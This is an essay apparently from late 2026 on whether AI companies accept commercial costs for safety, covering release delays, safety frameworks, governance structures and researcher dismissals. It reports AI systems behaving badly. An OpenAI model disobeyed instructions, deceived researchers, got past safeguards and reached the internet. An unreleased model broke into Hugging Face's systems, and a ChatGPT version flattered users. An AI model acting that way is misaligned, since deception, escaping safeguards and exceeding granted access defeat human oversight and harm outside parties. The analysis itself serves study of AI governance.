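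The delay was fairly short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and the company again paused training of its most advanced models. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

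OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample to the claim that the company always puts its release schedule first. The model was supposed to be a major improvement, but OpenAI dropped it weeks before launch because of researchers' concerns. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to drop it. During testing, the model disobeyed instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and businesses would not want to pay for an agent that might do the same to them. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else.

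Anthropic has also delayed training, once for more than a month, and on November 30 it announced a second delay of at least six weeks. Before that announcement, a spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". A reputation for caution helps a company sell to banks and hospitals, so the statement alone is weak evidence. The delays are stronger evidence because they cost the company money, whatever its motive.

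Companies have also limited releases instead of postponing them. OpenAI told the Post in 2024 that it had held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work". By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first. This costs less than a full delay because partners can pay. The US government has requested some staggered releases, so not all of them are voluntary.

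These cases make it harder for a company to argue that competition leaves it no choice. If OpenAI could stop training its latest models for two weeks in 2026, it could probably have postponed GPT-4o by two weeks in 2024, although it was then smaller and had less money in reserve.

### Whether early release makes AI safer

OpenAI has long defended frequent releases as a safety measure, which it calls iterative deployment. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman argued that no test can anticipate what millions of people will do with a model, so some faults will appear only in real use and are better discovered while models are still fairly weak. He also argued that a series of small improvements gives the public and lawmakers time to adjust, whereas a company that worked in secret for five years might surprise everyone with something far more powerful.

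The flattering version of ChatGPT supports part of this argument, because users noticed the flattery within days after OpenAI's tests had missed it. But a company learns from real use only about the harms it looks for, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of mental distress.

Early release is also a poor way to learn about irreversible harms. OpenAI can't take back a dangerous recipe that someone has copied, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't even withdraw the model.

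The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model running inside OpenAI, so early release would not have revealed the problem in time. The breach also suggests that a model is not safe just because it is unreleased. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. In this respect, the version customers would have used was safer than the one in the laboratory, and longer testing under the original conditions would have prolonged the danger.

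Even if iterative deployment is right, it does not justify short tests. It means releasing models in small steps, and GPT-4o would have been no larger a step if OpenAI had launched it a month later. A company could release a slightly better model every few months and still test each one thoroughly.

Defenders of shorter testing reasonably reply that research continues while a finished model waits, so if every release takes two months longer, each new model may be further ahead of the last one the public saw. This argument fails if the company also slows training during the wait, because the steps between releases then stay small. According to Mills's sources, OpenAI and Anthropic already have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, so frequent releases have not kept that gap small.

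The argument also omits the effect on rivals. An OpenAI launch gives users and lawmakers time to adapt to the model, but it also gives Google a reason to hurry. OpenAI's "code red" after Google's launch shows how strong that reaction can be. Releasing to a few hundred partners would provide some of the same lessons and might provoke less of a race, although they will miss problems that affect one user in a million.

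### When safety staff lose influence

The GPT-4o testers described what Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls "ethics suppression", in which a company has formal ethical oversight that has little effect on its decisions. Unlike ethics washing, which concerns a company's public image, suppression happens inside the company and needs no intention to deceive. It resembles the kind of decoupling in which staff follow a policy that fails to achieve its purpose. Frimpong adds an account of how this happens as competition increases: reviewers get less time, lose the power to stop a project, or share responsibility with so many departments that nobody can settle a dispute.

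The concept fits some of the evidence from OpenAI well. In 2024 the safety team had about a week to carry out a detailed procedure. In 2026 an internal team noticed the agents' message board, but the information did not reach the leaders who needed it. The concept does not fit the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because safety concerns prevailed there.

Frimpong's study gives much weaker support to the claim that competition is the cause. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using only public documents, such as company principles and news reports, which Frimpong coded alone. Frimpong chose the companies partly because they faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over AI governance. Because every company in the study has both features, it can't show that one leads to the other.

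Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, but concludes that even a company with mature oversight risks ethics suppression. Less visible conflict might equally mean that oversight is working. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need internal records of how often reviewers asked for a delay and how often they got one.

### What leaks leave out

News reports can make rushed safety testing look more common than it is, because employees rarely contact journalists about tests that were given enough time. Suppose that AI companies make 100 releases and rush the testing of 10. If employees leak details of half the rushed releases and complain about 2% of the others, the public would hear about five rushed releases and about two careful ones. Rushed releases would then make up roughly 70% of the releases in the news, but only 10% of all releases.

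But fear discourages employees from leaking. Several sources asked Kahn and colleagues for anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made others more cautious. If employees leaked word of only one rushed release in 20, most cases of rushed testing would never become public. Nobody knows the real rates, so a count of news stories can't establish how common rushed testing is.

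Companies' own announcements have a different bias, because a company can publicise its decision to pause a training run without mentioning a warning it overruled. It has less control over what becomes public when an incident harms another firm. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests and five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

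OpenAI appears in this evidence far more than any other company. According to 凤凰网, it has the most known cases of worrying model behaviour, about a dozen of which involved breaking into or trying to break into other organisations' systems. This may be because its practices are worse, because it investigates more thoroughly or because its employees talk more. Accounts from inside Google, xAI and the leading Chinese companies are too scarce for a fair comparison.

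## Whether caution costs a company money

OpenAI wrote that its new security work after the Hugging Face breach came at "great cost", yet product managers in the interview studies said careless AI products were harder to sell. These accounts can both be right, because the cost of caution depends a good deal on whether rivals have to be cautious too and on how many years the owners are willing to take into account.

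In the invented example with a rival, a month of extra testing leaves a company $25 million worse off if both companies wait and $45 million worse off if it waits alone. Suppose waiting alone also earns the company a reputation for safety, which draws customers from the rival and adds $12 million to its profit in each of the next five years.

| | Company waits alone | Both companies wait |
|---|---|---|
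| Result this year | loses $45m | each loses $25m |
| Profit from customers who switch, over five years | $60m | none |
| Total | gains $15m | each loses $25m |

A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit would refuse to wait in either case. A patient owner would wait, but would rather do it alone. A rule that binds both companies reduces the immediate loss, but also stops either from standing out as the careful one. The example leaves out the possibility that a common rule would make people trust AI more and bring new customers to both. The result also depends on how much the good name earns. If it brought in only $6 million a year, the company that waited alone would still be $15 million worse off after five years.

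### What start-ups gave up

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI development*, surveyed AI start-ups before ChatGPT existed and found that 58% had adopted a set of AI principles. Principles were more common among start-ups that shared data with large technology firms, had been affected by privacy rules, or had raised money from institutional investors after their first ("seed") round. The published version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), reports that some kinds of start-up were more likely to take costly steps to follow their policies, such as dropping training data or turning down business.

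The survey is decent evidence that principles can cost money, because a start-up that turns away a paying customer loses revenue. It is much weaker evidence of how much they cost, or of whether better customers arrived later. The link with funding does not show that principles attract investors, because the funding came first. Investors may have asked for a policy, or funded start-ups may have had time to write one.

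Impink (2024) later presented an enlarged survey, in which 59% of the 376 start-ups that replied had principles. The researchers had contacted 4,593 firms, so the true share would be 5% if none of the others had principles and 97% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but start-ups that are proud of their ethics probably answer such surveys more readily.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, almost 80% of the start-ups had taken at least one step in favour of ethics. Many of these steps, such as considering diversity when choosing training data, cost little compared with losing a customer, so the figure doesn't measure how many start-ups made a sacrifice.

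### A model with fewer hacking skills

The Chinese company Moonshot gave up some of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. It then published the model's weights, which anyone can now download. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which means it failed twice as many tasks. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

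A lower test score need not mean lower income. Some security firms, which attack their clients' systems to find security holes, would have paid for the missing ability, but most customers want help with ordinary programming and office work. Despite the cut, the model led the open-weight models on December 3 in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

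This caution may therefore have cost Moonshot very little. It may also have added very little safety, because a model that completes 81% of such tasks is still good at hacking. Removing one narrow skill costs a company less than delaying a launch, which holds back everything the model can do.

Moonshot had reasons to act besides concern for the public. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes growing fears that autonomous AI would speed up hacking. A company that ignored those fears might have faced trouble from governments. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) calls it unusual for a company to explain such a cut so frankly in a launch announcement. That frankness suggests Moonshot did not expect the news to drive customers away.

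### Refusing the Pentagon

Caution hurt Anthropic more visibly in 2026, when it refused to let the US military use Claude for all lawful purposes. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

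Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the appeals court's opinion. On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

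Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

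The contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. The total loss is probably larger, because other federal agencies were customers too and defence contractors can no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned investors, without giving a figure, that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or drop purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

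Some customers may have chosen Claude because they admired the refusal, but there is no good public measure of how many. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in the following months, but it was already doing so before the refusal, and other events complicate any comparison. In June, for instance, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1 (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). To isolate the effect of the refusal, Anthropic could compare its new subscriptions in the days around February 26 with its rivals' figures, and ask new customers why they signed up.

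The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money and accept a conflict to keep a limit on how its AI is used. A start-up that depended on one $200 million contract might not have survived the same decision.

### Share prices after AI failures

Caution can still pay if accidents cost enough. Economists often estimate the cost of an accident with an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with what the price would probably have done anyway. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the usual method. The researcher takes about a year of daily returns, ending two trading days before the event, and estimates how the share moves with the market:

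expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls 1% on the day of the news, the expected return is −1.2%. If the share falls 5.2%, the abnormal return is −4%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

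*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) applied the method to five American firms and found an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. For a bank worth $10 billion, those losses would be $2.1 billion and $13 million.

The larger number is a weak guide to AI companies. With only five firms, one large loss can account for most of the average: four losses of 5% and one of 85% also average 21%. The firms used AI but didn't develop it. They also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without incidents, and a struggling bank may be more likely to make mistakes.

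Other event studies of AI failures have also found that share prices fell, and that they fell more at small companies. But these averages may be unreliable. Much older research on cyberattacks has shown that losses that look highly significant can disappear once researchers correct for statistical biases.

Even an accurate figure would measure only the size of the loss, and the value of caution also depends on how much it reduces the chance of that loss. If better testing cut the chance of a 21% loss by one percentage point, it would be worth 0.21% of the company's value, or $21 million for the $10 billion bank. Testing that cost $30 million would not be worthwhile for the bank's shareholders.

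Event studies also miss most of the harm to other people, because a share price reflects only what the owners expect to lose. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its last funding round before it sold shares to the public, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The company's $50 million loss from the accident in the invented example would be about 0.005% of that, far too little to detect in a day's trading.

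The method is also of little use yet for assessing the rise in Anthropic's shares on the news of its six-week training delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so there was no year of ordinary returns to compare the rise with.

### Whether safety sells

People who think caution is good for business usually cite Anthropic. It talks about safety more than its main rivals do, and its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was well above OpenAI's $10 billion. Morningstar describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand.

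That doesn't show that safety caused the success, because Anthropic also sells a very good programming assistant. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, notes that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and expects growth to slow as the boom in AI coding ends. Programmers who use Claude all day because it writes good code add to Anthropic's revenue whether or not they think about safety.

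Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's own standards. He blamed a rough patch in which its models compared poorly with rivals', including several versions of Claude Opus that people disliked, and said the season may also have played a part. Anthropic's reputation for safety can't have changed much in three months, so model quality probably explains more of the short-term change in sales. Reputation could still matter earlier in the buying process. A bank might consider only suppliers it trusts and then choose the best model among them, in which case we couldn't judge from one slow quarter how much that trust is worth to a supplier.

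Whether caution costs a company money also depends on whom it protects. A business has good reason to pay for an assistant that keeps its files secret and doesn't invent figures, because those failures would hurt the business itself. AI companies seem to know this, since they typically keep business customers' data out of training by default. But the same business gains almost nothing extra from buying a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, because it would share in that benefit even if only its competitors paid for the safer model.

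Consumers' behaviour supports the claim less strongly. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones, and downloads of Grok rose during the scandal over its sexualised images. However, people in the study of companion apps became more inclined to quit when they felt manipulated. Consumers may well punish companies for harms they can recognise, but flattery is hard to spot.

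A researcher could test demand more directly by offering business buyers the same assistant at different prices and with different safety records. If buyers would pay 10% more for a better data-security record but nothing extra for a lower risk of catastrophe, the market would reward data security, while efforts to prevent catastrophe would depend on conscience or law.

### What Anthropic told investors

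Anthropic has a duty to weigh its shareholders' interests against others, including a public purpose that its share-offering documents define as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The documents don't specify how much money the company must give up to meet that duty, so a board could meet it by giving up $10 million or $10 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as leaving the company "wiggle room".

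A prospectus is awkward evidence of what a company's mission costs, because it serves two conflicting aims. Lawyers want it to mention everything that might reduce profits, so that disappointed investors can't sue, while the company wants people to buy the shares. Anthropic's warning that safety measures may affect revenue growth fits the lawyers' aim. Mowshowitz thinks the aim of selling shares prevailed overall, and that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety.

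He also reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. This makes commercial sense, because a company that slows down alone loses customers as well as time. Yet about a month after the filing, Anthropic announced its six-week delay without waiting for its rivals to agree. Either it valued the extra security more than the filing suggested, or it expected to lose few customers over a short delay.

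Anthropic could also afford to wait. Kedrosky calculates that it held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its cash earned $1.1 billion in interest in six months, more than its operating loss. As with the start-ups that had already raised money, its wealth may have made caution possible, rather than resulted from it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the people with the power to pause a release would keep that power after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that situation as a listed company.

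## Limits that companies set on themselves

A company can decide in advance when it will delay a product, so that the decision doesn't depend on how much money it can afford to lose at the time. AI companies have tried to do this with published safety frameworks, unusual forms of ownership and internal reviews. These limits are usually weak because the company that set them can also change them.

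### From a test result to a safeguard

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI set two thresholds for each, High and Critical.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined criminal might find a way round refusals. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for slower, deeper tests by experts. Staff also report on the safeguards and how well they work. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening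 them.

OpenAI rates a model's ability High if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. The company must then protect the model's weights from theft and have strong safeguards against misuse before release. It rates the ability Critical if the model could help an expert create a dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI must then stop developing the model until the company has specified safeguards that match the danger.

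These rules work only if the tests give a clear answer, which they often don't. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, though a company in a greater hurry could have used the same results to justify not applying them.

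Some thresholds are also vague. The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to a threshold that applies only after AI research has run at five times its 2024 speed for "several months". It calculates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first, which is right if "several" means seven months, but three months would give only 15 months' worth. OpenAI also classes a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as Critical, and that condition could be met sooner.

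Frameworks leave out most of the harms that users face. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm from a chatbot that flatters people in distress falls far below that threshold. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also dropped persuasion, an ability in which a researcher thought GPT-4o might have exceeded the company's limit. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and left it to other policies.

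The same version made automated tests the routine check, partly because OpenAI was releasing models more often. This supports the company's claim that automation had shortened its testing.

### Who can overrule a framework

The table compares OpenAI's rules of April 2025 with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as of February.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | A committee that company leaders appoint | Staff experts, with separate internal reviewers |
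| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |
| Who else can intervene | The board, which may reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose |
| Who can change the rules | Company leaders, after the committee's advice | The board, after consulting the trust |

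OpenAI's committee can't stop a release or, as OpenAI puts it, "filibuster", because the company's leaders may decide without it. The people with the most to gain from a launch therefore make the decision, unless the board steps in.

Anthropic's chief executive has similar power but must explain its use. The company promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to show regular staff the full text. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and the public version omits important information. The experts can publish their criticism but can't block anything, and their deadline may fall after Anthropic has made its decision.

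### When a rival is less careful

Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

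Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but there is a sensible argument for it. A criminal who can already get help from a rival's model gains little from OpenAI's, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would inconvenience honest users and prevent few crimes.

That argument is much weaker for a model that causes harm on its own. If a rival's model breaks into one hospital's computers and OpenAI's breaks into another's, the second break-in adds to the harm. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from using the clause here, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds. The clause also lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone who copies it. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in either of its August 2026 statements about its Astra model.

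### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic published its first framework in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company committed at the time to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, though it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

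It still promises to delay a model that could transform research in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

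Neither promise covers what seems the most likely case, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Leads in this industry are short, as GPT-5's was, and the second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is reckless.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also pointed to slow government action and to safeguards that no company can build alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

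This case is serious because a promise that a company can't keep doesn't protect anyone, and Anthropic could have hidden the problem by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. The invented example with a rival also supports it, since a company loses more by waiting alone than by waiting when its rival does too.

Gan's race model gives Anthropic's argument less support, because in the model a lab that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe a good deal less likely. However, the model assumes that all labs are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. That may be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing it.

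Critics can argue more simply that companies keep such promises only while doing so costs them little. In May 2025, Anthropic kept its promise to introduce stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, and did so "at reasonable costs". It then withdrew the promises that might have been very expensive to keep, before it had to act on them. The change log in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February. Some may have been improvements, but outsiders can hardly rely on a promise whose terms change every few weeks.

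The February revision fits both explanations, because trying to keep an impossible promise is also expensive. Anthropic's training delay in November suggests that the company will still accept a loss. But it chose the delay and its length at the time, and the 2023 rule was meant to settle such things beforehand. The critics seem to be right about what the promises were worth, even if Anthropic is right about why it couldn't keep them.

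### OpenAI's first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the level its framework calls Critical. The company paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

That was narrower than a complete halt. By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met the new controls, while OpenAI kept a significant number of other tasks on hold. The partial halt may still have complied with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that standard itself, under time pressure, when it already had the model.

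OpenAI had planned to update its safety framework earlier, writing in 2025 that it expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the finished product, is dated September 3.

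The framework had some effect. It gave staff a recognised reason to stop work that was making money for the company's future, and OpenAI announced the problem within a day of reaching its conclusion. It had much less influence on the length of the delay. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the system card, and outsiders can't tell whether that was enough time.

### Scoring what companies disclose

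Outsiders can assess whether companies keep these promises, though they can't enforce them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies made to the US government. They turned each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that a company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

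A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found the company's security to be poor. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences, although they could let an independent auditor confirm that the defences exist. A high score is also limited as evidence, since OpenAI came first even though it had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week in 2024.

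The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. The experts use public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire to grade areas such as risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling much more capable AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies, including xAI and Meta, received a D or D−. No company received higher than a D for its plans to control much more capable AI.

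These grades depend more on judgement than the White House scores do. The institute has called for a pause in AI development, and its president, Max Tegmark, was among those who commented on OpenAI's 2025 framework. The institute's choice of questions may reflect its views, even though others do the grading. Companies may also lose marks for not answering the questionnaire.

An average grade can hide a serious failure. If a company earned a B in five equally weighted subjects and an F in the sixth, its average would be 2.5, halfway between a C (2) and a B (3). That looks acceptable even if the F is in catastrophe prevention. Scores are most useful for finding specific gaps, such as missing evidence on the security of model weights, and for tracking whether a company closes them.

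### Who can enforce a company's mission

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to limit profit's influence on their decisions through their legal form. Each runs its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose, but lets them decide how much to give up.

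Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are registered, users and bystanders can't sue to enforce the balance. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the company. If it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion, 2% would have cost more than $19 billion, whereas a charity could afford the $2 million of shares needed to sue a listed company. The charity would probably lose, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

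OpenAI began as a charity and later put its business into a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In October 2025, it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation without the cap. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, secured conditions before allowing the change. Directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee can also stop a release that the company's framework would permit.

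On paper, that committee has the power that OpenAI's internal advisers lack, but its independence is less certain. After the change, the boards of the charity and the company had almost the same members, and most of the charity's wealth is shares in the company. Two members of the safety committee had publicly defended the disputed release of o1 in 2024.

In an earlier dispute, the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The board had not accused him of releasing a dangerous product, so the dispute wasn't a clear test of whether it could put safety ahead of profit. But it showed that a board's legal right to remove a chief executive can have little effect when the staff could take the business elsewhere.

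Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's shares. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the arrangement after the company sold shares to the public. The trust elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share held by the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

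Public shareholders therefore can't vote out a board for delaying a model, which removes one source of commercial pressure. They can't make the founders slow down either. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their shares. This pledge weakens their personal reason to seek profit but doesn't remove it, since a higher share price means more money to give.

The trustees are in the best position to enforce Anthropic's mission because they can replace directors without losing their own money. Their power does not expire, but the company's rules allow changes to it. They would also need to know about a dangerous decision in time to act, but under the February policy, the chief executive normally tells the trust about a risk report after approving it.

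### Reviews that can stop a launch

A launch gate is a review that a product must pass before release, such as the ethics reviews at the best-organised companies in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues. It works only if someone who doesn't answer to the product team can block the release, and if senior managers can't easily overrule that person in private.

It also matters what a company does when staff aren't sure whether a test is safe. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, on-call staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI has since reversed the default, so staff no longer have to prove that something is dangerous before they stop it. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to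 pause the work. The word "expected" leaves some room for exceptions, such as just before a launch, and OpenAI hasn't published how often staff have paused work.

A release gate could use the same principle. Reviewers might have ten days, and the launch would wait if they hadn't reached a conclusion by then. Many companies instead fix the launch date first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Product managers can't give themselves the power to delay a product, which Smith and colleagues list among the steps that need support from the whole organisation. They point to German start-ups where ethical practices succeeded because staff were already used to making decisions as a group, as is common in German companies. An American start-up can't easily create that habit by writing a policy.

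Promotion criteria would have to change too, since many product managers advance by launching products. A company could also hold back part of a manager's bonus for two years and reduce it if the product caused serious harm. Managers would then have less reason to rush, but they would also have a reason to hide harm until the two years were over, so someone outside the product team would need to measure it.

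### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Formal gates miss problems that only a few people know about, so companies also need ways for staff to object. OpenAI lets employees report suspected violations of its framework and ask for a summary of test results. Anthropic promises anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and quarterly updates to its board. Complaints about the officer who runs Anthropic's policy must go to at least one board member. The company also promises not to use contracts that stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

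The most prominent recent dispute over such protection was at OpenAI. In early October 2026, Tech Times UK (*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026) and other outlets reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company replied.

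*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what the researchers had done.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

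Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator what it needed. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for strict rules, because details of how its models break into computers could help criminals. Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge the dismissals. They would need to know what the researchers shared, what METR was entitled to see, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches.

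The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals. The researchers feared that the company's messages about them had discouraged open disagreement, and *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports that they warned of a "chilling" effect. Colleagues who don't know which rule the researchers were said to have broken can't tell how to avoid breaking it, and their safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible. No one has measured whether employees now tell evaluators less.

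OpenAI could reduce the problem without revealing any secrets. It could give staff a written list of what they may share with each evaluator, and have non-executive board members review any dismissal of a safety researcher. Anthropic's written protections might not have helped Korbak either. They cover staff who report that the company has broken its own policy or who raise safety concerns in public, but his dispute was about an ordinary part of his work.

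## Laws and liability

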